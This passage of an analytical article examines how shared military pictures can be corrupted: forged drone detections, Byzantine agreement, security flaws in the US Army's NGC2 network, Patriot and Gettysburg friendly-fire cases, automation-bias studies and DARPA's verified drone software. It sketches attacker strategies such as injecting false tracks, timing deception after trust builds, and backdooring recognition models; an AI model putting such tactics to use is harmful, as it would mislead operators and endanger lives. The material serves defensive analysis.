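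A second detector can also help, provided its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If both have the same error rates and the operator looks only at objects that both flag, the list contains 64 forged objects and about 250 genuine ones, so about one flag in five is correct. However, 16 more forgeries are missed. Waiting for several reports has a similar effect, because accidental recognition errors tend to be brief. In the vehicle data that Liu and colleagues examined, most of these errors lasted only a short time, and most involved objects more than 50 metres away.

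SABER's false alarms concern whole devices, and each one can do more harm. Suppose one of a unit's six drones is dishonest, and the estimator wrongly flags 5.6 per cent of honest devices, as SABER did when attackers inserted objects into finished detections. If the errors are independent, it has a 25 per cent chance of flagging at least one of the five honest drones. A unit that switched off every flagged drone would then also lose sight of the ground that the wrongly flagged drone was watching.

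### Voting where views overlap

If three drones can see a road and only one reports a tank there, the other two outvote it. But when only one drone can see the next valley, no other drone can contradict its report of a tank. Even if the unit has a hundred drones, the other 99 have no information about the valley, so the lack of reports from them isn't evidence either way.

With two drones over the valley, one honest and one dishonest, their reports conflict and the unit knows that something is wrong. It does not know which drone to believe unless one has a better record than the other. Liu and colleagues concede that SABER cannot resolve this case either. Outvoting one dishonest drone takes two honest ones with a view of the same place, and in general

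*observers needed at one place = 2 × dishonest observers + 1*

Assigning several drones to each sector reduces the number of sectors a unit can watch. Ten drones can watch ten sectors if each needs one drone, but only three if each needs three. A unit could instead watch most sectors with one drone each and send another to check when a report would change a decision. That takes time, and a real tank may leave before the second drone arrives, so an empty road would not prove that the first report was false.

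An attacker who controls a device can also exploit the checking. CAD marks an area as unknown if one car reports it as free and another as occupied, unless the receiving car can see the area itself. The attacker can therefore contradict correct reports on purpose and make part of the shared map unusable, even though every sensor still works.

A majority can also be wrong when every drone reports what it detected, because a good decoy can fool all of them or they may share a poisoned model.

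### Agreement with and without signatures

Drones that work without a central server must also make sure they all count the same votes. A compromised drone can prevent this by reporting a tank to one neighbour and an empty road to another, so that the two draw different maps. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) analyses this problem using generals who surround a city, communicate by messenger and must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors.

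Without signatures, three participants cannot cope with one traitor. Suppose drone A tells drone B that there is a tank, and drone C tells B that A reported an empty road. Either A gave them different reports or C is lying about what A said, and B cannot tell which. A fourth participant solves the problem. Each drone passes on what it heard from A and then uses the majority version, so one traitor can no longer make the honest drones disagree. Lamport and colleagues proved the general rule:

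*participants needed ≥ 3 × traitors + 1*

A group of four drones can therefore tolerate one compromised member, a group of seven can tolerate two, and a group of ten can tolerate three. This takes more drones than outvoting a false observation does, because compromised drones can also misreport what the others sent.

Unforgeable signatures prevent that second kind of lie. If C has to pass on A's report with A's signature, C cannot change it without the others noticing. If A signs two contradictory reports, the honest drones can compare them and know that A is the traitor. The honest drones can then agree despite any number of traitors, as long as they can reach one another. The proofs also require that messages arrive and that a drone notices when one is missing, which is hard to guarantee under jamming.

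An enemy who extracts the key from a captured drone can sign false reports only as that drone, unless the fleet shares one key, as Unitree's robots did.

Devices can all agree on a report that is false. Lamport and colleagues noted that a faulty sensor can supply a meaningless value and that their method only ensures that everyone uses the same value. For important inputs, they recommended several separate sensors, such as more than one radar in a missile defence system. Signatures would let a unit confirm that all its drones hold the same report of a tank in the valley and identify which drone sent it, but the unit would still have to send a second drone to check whether the tank was there.

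## The US Army's new command network

The US Army is building Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a network that merges reports from a division's drones, vehicles, weapons and soldiers into one common operational picture. In September 2025 an Army official warned of a very high risk that an enemy could get into an early version of NGC2 and stay there undetected. The network contains AI, but the official's published findings concern access rules, missing logs and ordinary software flaws. The Army says it fixed many of the problems within days or weeks. In July 2026 about 10,000 soldiers took part in a mock battle in the Californian desert to test NGC2.

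### From separate systems to one map

When the US military replaced pins on cork boards with computers, its artillery, intelligence and other specialists each developed their own systems. Drone video sometimes stayed with the intelligence staff, who had to tell others what they saw, either digitally or by radio, according to DefenseScoop's *How the Army built Next-Gen Command and Control*. NGC2 is meant to show all these specialists the same data on the same map. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose 4th Infantry Division tested it, says in Defense One's *Army moves to link a full division with its next-gen C2 prototype* (2026) that he can now look things up instead of holding an hour-long staff meeting.

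When the artillery uses the network, a forward observer, a soldier who finds targets for the guns, carries a handheld device linked to the division's main system. Algorithms identify the type of data the device sends and publish the data to the artillery's map and firing software. An officer then sends the mission to the guns and can follow it to the end, as Bailey and Walker describe in *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (2026). Sensors on a few vehicles also report fuel and ammunition, and sensors on soldiers report their vital signs.

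GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), a report by the auditors who work for Congress, describes four layers:

1. Transport: the radios, satellite links and other connections that move data.
2. Infrastructure: computers and storage, both in the cloud and in the field.
3. Data: the common source from which applications take information and to which they publish it.
4. Applications: the tools soldiers use, including the shared map.

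Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, leads work on the data layer. Its Lattice software handles data in the field, while Palantir, a data analysis company, supplies the part that runs in the cloud. A third company, Raft, provides tools that convert data between formats, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). By August 2026, NGC2 had 45 applications and more than 60 vendors were working on it, according to AFCEA's *Army Establishes the Way Forward With NGC2 Ecosystem* (2026).

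AI works mainly in the top two layers. It helps soldiers recognise targets, predict what supplies they will need and plan missions. In the spring 2025 prototype, machine-learning tools also sorted and prepared data before anyone saw it. A mistake in such a tool could make the map wrong even if every sensor was correct, and an intruder who altered the tool could cause such a mistake deliberately.

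### What the September 2025 memo found

Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the Army's information office, signed an internal memo about the NGC2 prototype on 5 September 2025. The trade publication Breaking Defense obtained the memo, and Pomerleau reported on it in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Reuters also saw the memo, and Stone's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025) details it.

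Chiulli found that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or duties. DJI's servers had the same weakness, which let one vacuum owner reach thousands of other people's machines. An enemy who captured a single logged-in tablet could have read everything the division had put into the system. The Army has since connected sensors, so the data could now include which vehicles are short of ammunition and how many soldiers are wounded, which would help an enemy choose where to attack.

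An intruder might also have been able to change the map. It is unclear from the published parts of the memo whether an ordinary user could alter other people's entries, so a flawed application is the more likely route. Applications publish to the shared data layer, and someone who controlled one could add a nonexistent enemy battery to the map or remove a friendly platoon from it. Removing the platoon could be worse, because the division's own guns might then fire on it.

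The prototype ran third-party applications that had not been through an Army security assessment. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 unassessed flaws. Code scans usually list many flaws that an attacker cannot reach, so some of these were probably harmless, but the Army could not know how many were dangerous until someone had assessed them.

The prototype also kept no log of what users did. Suppose people and applications add 10,000 entries to a division's map in a day, through 500 accounts, and an officer discovers that one enemy battery on the map does not exist. With a log, the staff can look up which account added the battery and check that account's other entries. Accounts average 20 entries each, so this would take about ten minutes at 30 seconds per entry. Without a log, the staff can't tell whether the battery was a recognition error, a tired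 observer's mistake or an intruder's work. Any of the other 9,999 entries could have come from the same source, and checking them all would take 83 hours.

If a soldier reports a stolen tablet, the staff also can't tell without logs whether the thief changed the map. They must either distrust the map, which may be correct, or keep using it even though it may be false. They can't find out what the thief read either, so they would have to assume that the enemy knows their plans.

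A log would not solve all of this, because it identifies an account rather than the person holding the tablet. An intruder with enough access can also delete it, as the attackers in Poland did when they reset the firewalls. The Army would need to keep a copy where a compromised account or application could not reach it.

### The replies

Anduril told Reuters the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and said the company had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said in early October he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities, and that many of the problems had taken days or weeks to fix. In an earlier statement, reported in BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, he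 described the memo as part of a process for ranking vulnerabilities and reducing the risk from them. The division's next test began on 15 September without delay, according to dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2*.

Much of this is fair. Anduril had a working prototype eight weeks after winning the contract, and software that young usually has serious flaws. Security reviewers are supposed to find them before many soldiers depend on the system, and Chiulli did. There is no public report of an intruder using these weaknesses.

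The replies do not address all of the findings. Palantir spoke only for its own product, but Chiulli also wrote about access and logging across the whole system. It is unclear from Garciga's remark about the one remaining application whether the prototype now had logs and limits on what each user could see. Chiulli had also criticised a "rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight, and repairing the existing applications would not have changed how the Army admitted new ones.

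In mid-October 2025 Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who was responsible for the Army's networks, still described finer access control as a goal, according to GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*. He was discussing Army data in general, so the prototype may already have had simpler limits on access.

### Scanning and quarantine in 2026

By summer 2026 the Army had changed how it admitted applications, directly addressing the finding about unassessed ones. Each application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it, and security teams keep scanning it afterwards, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. The Army has excluded vendors that could not meet its security requirements.

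The Army also made logging in easier. Soldiers had complained about repeatedly typing long passwords in combat gloves and moving vehicles, so the vendors switched to a single login with further security checks in the background. Depending on how those checks work, a captured tablet might stay logged in for longer. That would make it more important to limit what each account can access and to cut off lost devices quickly.

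During a recent test, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators examined whether someone had compromised it. Axios does not report what they concluded. By cutting off a suspicious application without waiting for a person to decide, the Army could stop an intruder from moving further into the network.

If the alarm is false, quarantine takes a working tool away from soldiers, possibly in the middle of a fight. An enemy who learned what sets off the monitor might trigger false alarms on purpose. Quarantine also doesn't remove what the application has already published. If the application had been adding false objects for an hour, they would stay on the map until somebody identified them, which again requires a log.

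### Testing under attack

In May 2026 the 4th Infantry Division fought a mock enemy in the Ivy Mass exercise in Colorado. The attackers included 11 cyber units, which probed the network for gaps, and a dozen high-powered jammers, according to Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army’s efforts to jam its own forces* (2026). Partial jamming worked especially well. Soldiers mistook the poor connection for an ordinary fault and tried to repair it, and at first did not think to use the equipment that would have detected the jamming. Developers are working on algorithms for NGC2 that would tell users whether a poor connection is due to jamming or an ordinary fault.

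Engineers also fitted vehicles' communications cables with devices that imitated jamming without transmitting anything. Reports of soldiers overcoming interference rose from two or three in a typical exercise to hundreds, according to Feeney's *Emulating the invisible threat* (2026). The rise was probably due to more interference as well as soldiers' growing ability to recognise it.

The largest test, Project Convergence Capstone 6, took place at Fort Irwin, California, in late July. Ellis said in Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026) that the shared map "really worked". It showed where his soldiers were and where they believed the enemy was, which helped the division fire and move faster. Joseph Welch, the official in charge of buying the system, said at an AFCEA conference that connections had stayed strong under persistent attack.

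Soldiers gave a less favourable account in DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), whose reporter spent four days at the exercise. They described fairly frequent connection problems, overheating hardware and applications that did not show all the data they needed. Some cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Axios reports that some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of NGC2. Welch and the soldiers could both be right, because a division's network can keep working while individual users lose their connection. Those users did lose their view, but only temporarily and not because of a breach.

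Other soldiers kept whiteboard maps as a backup because they were still learning to use their tablets. The whiteboards would also have helped against an intruder, who cannot alter them over the network, but they go out of date unless somebody keeps redrawing them.

The accounts of these exercises cover broken connections in much more detail than false information. At Fort Irwin, a simulation team sent NGC2 messages from imaginary units to create a realistic volume of traffic. Its leader hoped to have a fuller model of effects such as jamming by the next experiment, according to Borgeson's *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (2026). Neither Breaking Defense nor the Army's articles on Ivy Mass describe an attempt to put a forged object on the map or to corrupt an AI model. The Army may have tested this without publishing the results, since they would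 be useful to an enemy.

### What independent reviewers have published

GAO's August 2026 report focuses on cost and schedule. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, but it has no estimate of the total cost and no schedule showing which units will get the system and when. GAO did not assess whether the Army had corrected the faults in Chiulli's memo. It cites the Army's test command, which evaluated an exercise in early 2026 and found the transport layer resilient, although the exercise had not pushed that layer to its limits. The command left a review of the system's vulnerabilities to later tests.

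The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, has no chapter on NGC2 among its Army programmes. This is not surprising, because NGC2 was an early prototype in the year the report covers. But it means the public evidence for the repairs comes mostly from the Army and its contractors.

Meanwhile, the Army is expanding the network. On 30 September 2026 it gave Anduril a $162.8 million contract that could rise to $1.8 billion, and in October it announced that nine companies would share $93.6 million to build more applications, according to Ceder's *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (2026). I Corps, which commands troops across the Pacific region, will receive NGC2 next. Its commander wants the whole corps to have the system by the end of fiscal 2027 but says this depends on funding, according to Ceder's *Timing to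 roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says* (2026).

### The case for and against one picture

A shared map makes errors easier to notice. If a drone reports tanks on a road and a forward observer nearby reports none, both reports appear on the same map and anyone can see the conflict. With separate systems, the intelligence staff might have the tanks on their screen and the artillery might not, without either knowing that their pictures differ. Once the staff have settled the question, they can correct one map instead of several systems. A single network also lets staff work far apart instead of gathering at one large command post, which makes them harder to kill.

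The same features help an intruder, because someone who can delete a symbol from the shared map deletes it for everyone, including people who might have noticed it was missing. Endsley and Jones warned that when everyone in a group has the same wrong picture, there is no disagreement to alert them to the error. The old systems were slow partly because people had to pass information on by hand, but each of them could question it.

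More applications also mean more ways in. If each has the same chance *p* of containing a flaw that an enemy can use, and the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* applications has such a flaw is

*1 − (1 − p)^n*

| Chance of a usable flaw in each application | At least one among 5 applications | At least one among 45 applications |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 36% |
| 2% | 10% | 60% |
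| 5% | 23% | 90% |

The percentages in the first column are invented, but they illustrate why careful screening may not be enough. Even if the Army's checks leave only a 2 per cent chance of a usable flaw in each application, an enemy will more likely than not find one among 45 applications. In practice, flaws are not fully independent, because companies often use the same free software components. This makes an enemy somewhat less likely to find a way in, but makes it more likely that one flaw opens several applications at once.

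The two divisions that tested NGC2 used different data layers until the summer of 2026, one from Anduril and one from Lockheed Martin. In June the Army chose Anduril's for both, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline*. Sharing a data layer makes it easier for the divisions to exchange information and lets the Army fix a problem once for both. But a flaw in Anduril's Lattice that would have affected only one division could now affect both.

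The Army can keep many of the benefits of sharing while reducing the harm from a breach, because reading the map and changing it are separate permissions. Strict limits on reading would work against the purpose of NGC2, which is to let an artillery officer see what the supply staff see. Limits on changing entries would interfere much less, because a supply application does not need to move an enemy battery on the map and an artillery application does not need to alter a fuel report. With these limits, an intruder in the supply application could still falsify fuel levels but could not change the enemy's positions. An enemy with a captured observer's device could still report false targets, because the device needs permission to report targets.

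NGC2 can also produce a second picture of the battle when the network breaks. Some vehicles carry computers that run applications locally, and in an exercise in early 2026 a cavalry squadron cut off from the division's cloud kept tracking the battle on its own. When the connection returned, the squadron and the division exchanged data. If an intruder had altered the division's map during the outage, the squadron would still have had an unaltered copy of its own area. Software that merges the two versions automatically could erase the differences before anyone saw them. Showing the staff the conflicts before merging the versions would slow the reconnection but give them a chance to notice the tampering.

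## How people decide when the display is wrong

A false symbol on a shared map does most of its harm when somebody acts on it. Some of the best-documented cases come from air defence. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In both cases the crews' displays showed an incoming missile. The causes were faults, bad procedures and poor design rather than an attack, and the software followed programmed rules, without machine learning. But a crew with a minute to decide faces much the same problem whether a fault or an intruder put the missile on the screen.

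### How Patriot came to fire by itself

A Patriot battery's radar detects objects in the sky, and its computer classifies them. In semi-automatic mode the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist, worked on Patriot for the US Army for more than 35 years. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates much lower, among many friendly aircraft and more ambiguous tracks. The Army advised crews not to use the automatic mode when it introduced Patriot in 1984. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control every step, so crews used the mode in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army came to trust it. Hawley warned against this trust in an unpublished 1992 paper.

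In 2003 the batteries' task was to stop ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals, but they had no assigned role against aircraft.

### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the battery's display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the crew. The descending jet had met the software's criteria for such a missile. These criteria were very broad because they covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have.

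The crew had about one minute to decide. They checked the track with IFF (identification friend or foe), which sends a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically, but they received no answer. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had failed, most likely because it had lost power, and that the Tornado's crew did not know. The equipment had passed a check before take-off, but investigators found no firm evidence that it had answered any signal during the mission.

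The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, although a jet whose IFF had no power might not have replied to this simpler form either.

Another unit's view of the airspace would have been a better check. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a wider view would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. Waiting would probably have helped too, because the software would have reclassified the jet as its path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

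US Central Command's investigators decided that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The F/A-18

After losing the Tornado, commanders had the batteries keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody switched a launcher to ready. Hawley believes they wanted a second look at each target.

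On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier when a battery reported an Iraqi missile to its command centre. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and judged that the missile was aimed at the battery itself. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident".

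Hawley writes that the tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The Washington Post reports instead that the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley's version fits better with Central Command's statement, quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status".

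The accounts also differ on what the radars had detected. Central Command found that the operators had mistaken the jet for a missile, but did not explain why. According to Hawley, there was no missile, and radio interference had created a false track. Near the end of its flight, the Patriot interceptor switched on its own seeker, searched for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18. If so, the operators probably did not know they were firing at an aircraft.

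One possible source of false tracks is two similar radars following the same aircraft, as suggested by Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*. A radar calculates distance from the time its pulse takes to return, so it could misplace an object if it picked up an echo of another radar's pulse:

*error in distance = speed of light × error in time ÷ 2*

An error of one ten-thousandth of a second would shift the object's apparent position by 15 kilometres. This was an outsider's guess, as the title indicates.

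False tracks also appeared on other days. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery, described in *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004) how the screens showed missiles that did not exist and American aircraft misidentified as missiles. The Register (2004) quotes an account of a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, who ran in shouting "Don't shoot!"

### Where awareness failed

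Endsley's levels of perceiving, understanding and foreseeing fit the two shootdowns fairly well.

| Aircraft | What went wrong | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado | The jet's IFF did not answer, and its own crew had no warning of the fault | Perceiving |
| Tornado | The battery could not see other units' picture of the airspace | Perceiving |
| Tornado | The crew accepted that a descending jet was an anti-radiation missile | Understanding |
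| Tornado | The crew did not expect the track to change if they waited | Foreseeing |
| F/A-18 | The display showed a missile that did not exist (on Hawley's account) | Perceiving |
| F/A-18 | Operators took matching reports as strong confirmation | Understanding |
| F/A-18 | The tactical director did not expect ready launchers to fire by themselves | Foreseeing |

The two batteries that reported White's jet used the same kind of equipment, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. If Postol is right, the radars may even have created the false track together.

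### What reviewers blamed and what the services changed

The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the panel counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, and more than 60 Patriot units could have observed them, so even a tiny error rate was likely to kill somebody.

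The panel found that the encrypted form of IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that air defence systems shared far less information than people assumed. It criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation as suited to a heavy missile attack, when these crews faced thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile, and recommended giving operators more control.

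Hawley is less hopeful about that remedy, because people are very poor at watching a machine that almost always works and stepping in at the right moment. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the Army's study of the shootdowns, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Vane also worried about "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*.

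Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) places part of the responsibility on how the military buys and develops software. Hawley similarly complains that the Pentagon usually leaves most testing until a system is nearly complete, when there is little time or money to redesign it.

The British recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit show a warning for every kind of IFF failure. The US Army added more oversight of decisions to fire and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. But by 2017 the Army had not made training much longer, and Hawley reports that similar mistakes still happened in tests, especially when events didn't follow the script.

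### Broken safeguards on the USS Gettysburg

In December 2024 the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. It shot down one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. The ship's crew had mistaken the jets for cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had attacked the carrier's strike group that night.

The sailors on duty did not know that the cruiser's IFF was faulty, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Its link for exchanging positions with aircraft had also failed repeatedly. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Navy's investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working. An aircraft that does not answer a working IFF may be hostile. The display may look the same when the IFF is broken, although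 the lack of an answer then provides no information.

Someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the strike group's watch captain did not order a ceasefire until almost five minutes after the first report of firing. The Navy also blamed poor teamwork. The cruiser had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting software on its warships and started 15 training initiatives.

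### Experiments with AI advice

Accident reports can't show how often people follow bad advice, because they leave out the times when a crew checked and held fire. Experiments can measure this. Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024).

Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their shape and practiced for five rounds. In each of ten more rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the suggestion was right. They described its source either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing.

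Overall, participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those who knew a little more, and fell to 16 per cent for those who knew most. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answer more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent of the time for those who got every round right.

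The advice was often right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. Among people with low practice scores, the share of changes that corrected an error rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their knowledge of AI increased. This knowledge seems to have helped them choose which advice to follow.

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. The figures for wrong and right advice come from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves.

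| Measure | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as refusing right AI advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed answer when the source was "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
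| Changed answer when the source was still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less likely to follow a wrong aid but just as likely to refuse a right one. The evidence about refusals is doubtful. The analysis is described as covering rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but it seems to include nearly all rounds with AI advice. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there would be about 524 such rounds, and the analysis covers 516. Cadets who were right from the start, and whose answers the AI confirmed, may have been counted as refusing good advice.

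The difference in following wrong advice is more convincing, but military training may not be the cause. The public did little better than guessing in practice, so they had more reason to follow advice. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. In addition, the public took part in 2022, before chatbots were common, and there was no group of untrained cadets for comparison.

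### Ignoring a good system

In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues cite this as a case of people wrongly rejecting a machine, because the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian but the crew overrode it under extreme stress. More caution about computers would not have prevented that mistake.

A failure can make such rejection more likely. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which people distrusted a system after seeing it fail, even if it was normally very reliable. Neither their own experiment nor the West Point one measured this effect.

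Commanders stopped trusting Patriot after the F/A-18 shootdown. The Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. The batteries needed specific permission for each shot, and a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for them to get it. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No one died as a result, because Iraq launched no more missiles that Patriot would have had to stop. The restriction may have been sensible when friendly flights so outnumbered missiles, but it could have been disastrous under heavy attack. The Air Force still kept similar control over Patriot's shots in 2017.

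### What an attacker could gain from this

None of these crews or volunteers faced deliberate deception, so applying the findings to it is an inference. The main difference is that faults occur at random, whereas an attacker can choose when to show a crew false data.

A false display would probably be most effective during a real attack, when crews have little time and expect the enemy. The *Gettysburg* fired after a Houthi attack that had come earlier than its crew expected. Ryan reports in *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during Iranian attacks in March 2026, although the cause was still under investigation at the time. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice when the task was harder.

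An attacker would also benefit from waiting until people trusted the system. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more errors from over-relying on an aid that is constantly accurate than on one whose accuracy varies. An intruder in a drone unit's server could leave the map correct for weeks, then add a column of tanks where the officers already expected one. If two drones appeared to report it, the officers would probably become more confident, as the Patriot operators did.

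The intruder could also hide a real column, and it is harder to say how people would respond. The West Point study measured only whether people followed wrong advice, so it could not test whether they would fail to act because the system had given no warning.

An attacker can also gain by making a crew doubt correct data. Suppose a crew wants to minimise deaths and cannot tell real missile tracks from false ones. It should fire only if

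*chance that the missile is real > deaths from a wrong shot ÷ (deaths from a wrong shot + deaths from a missed missile)*

Suppose a wrong shot kills 2 people and a missed missile kills 20. The crew should then fire only if the chance that a track is real is above 2 ÷ 22, or about 9 per cent. With nine real missiles and two false tracks, that chance is 82 per cent, so the crew should fire. If an attacker adds 100 false tracks, the chance falls to 8 per cent and the crew should hold fire, even though the nine missiles are still coming. The numbers are invented, and a real crew would have other clues, but the example shows how false data can protect a real attack even if nobody believes the data.

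Machine learning would make a later investigation harder. The British inquiry could identify the criteria that the Tornado had met and recommend narrower ones, but a neural network has no list of criteria to examine. Even after testing it on similar images, investigators might be unable to tell an ordinary error from a backdoor.

### What reduces these errors

West Point cadets still followed wrong advice about 8 per cent of the time they received it, compared with 18 per cent for the public. This difference is the best available measure of what military training might achieve, but it is probably an upper estimate, because the cadets also differed from the public in other ways.

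The cadets changed their answers about half as often when the source was described as still being tested. In the nine-country study, the same information changed people's response to AI advice by only about 1.7 percentage points. The description was unrelated to whether a particular suggestion was right, so a general warning can lead people to reject good advice along with bad. It would be more useful to tell a crew exactly what has failed. If the sailors on the *Gettysburg* had known that their IFF was faulty, they would have had reason to look for other evidence that the jets were friendly.

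Independent information should reduce both errors, because it can contradict a false display or confirm a true one. Neither aircraft experiment measured the size of this effect, because participants received only one suggestion at a time. The evidence comes from cases such as the Tornado, where the inquiry thought a wider picture would probably have helped. Kahn and colleagues also cite findings that the most effective designs get people to check a system's output themselves, while simplistic explanations can increase misplaced trust.

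An army could measure how often its crews believe false tracks and how often they reject real ones by adding false tracks to exercises, along with real tracks that look unlikely. If it added only false tracks, crews could score well by doubting everything on the screen.

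## Keeping and regaining control after a breach

Training helps crews question a false display, but it doesn't restore control of a drone that has stopped following their commands. To keep or regain control, an army has to prepare its devices before a breach, contain the damage during it and repair the fleet afterwards. The best-tested preparation comes from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, which tested it by having professional hackers attack a helicopter in flight.

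### Mathematically verified aircraft software

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) used a hobbyist's quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a two-tonne helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. According to DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025), Boeing's engineers were confident the helicopter was immune to cyberattack. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues) reports that the attacking team broke into the helicopter within an hour.

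The quadcopter was even easier to hijack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes how attackers got in through its video camera, overwrote the keys that protected its link to the ground station, and flew it to their own base. A flaw in the camera software let them take control because nothing separated that software from the rest of the system.

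The researchers therefore separated the programs. Both aircraft carry a mission computer, which handles the radio and camera, and a flight computer, which steers. On the mission computer the team installed seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what memory each program may use and which programs may exchange messages. Earlier mathematical proofs, checked by computer, had shown that seL4 matches its specification and keeps programs apart except where the designers allow a connection. Such proofs cover every possible input, not just the ones somebody has tested.

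The team also verified a model of how the aircraft's components communicate. For the helicopter, this included the rule that it must not act on a message from a ground station without sufficient authority. The team rewrote the quadcopter's flight controls and the helicopter's critical control and communication functions in Ivory, a programming language that rules out common memory errors. According to DARPA, this replaced about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code.

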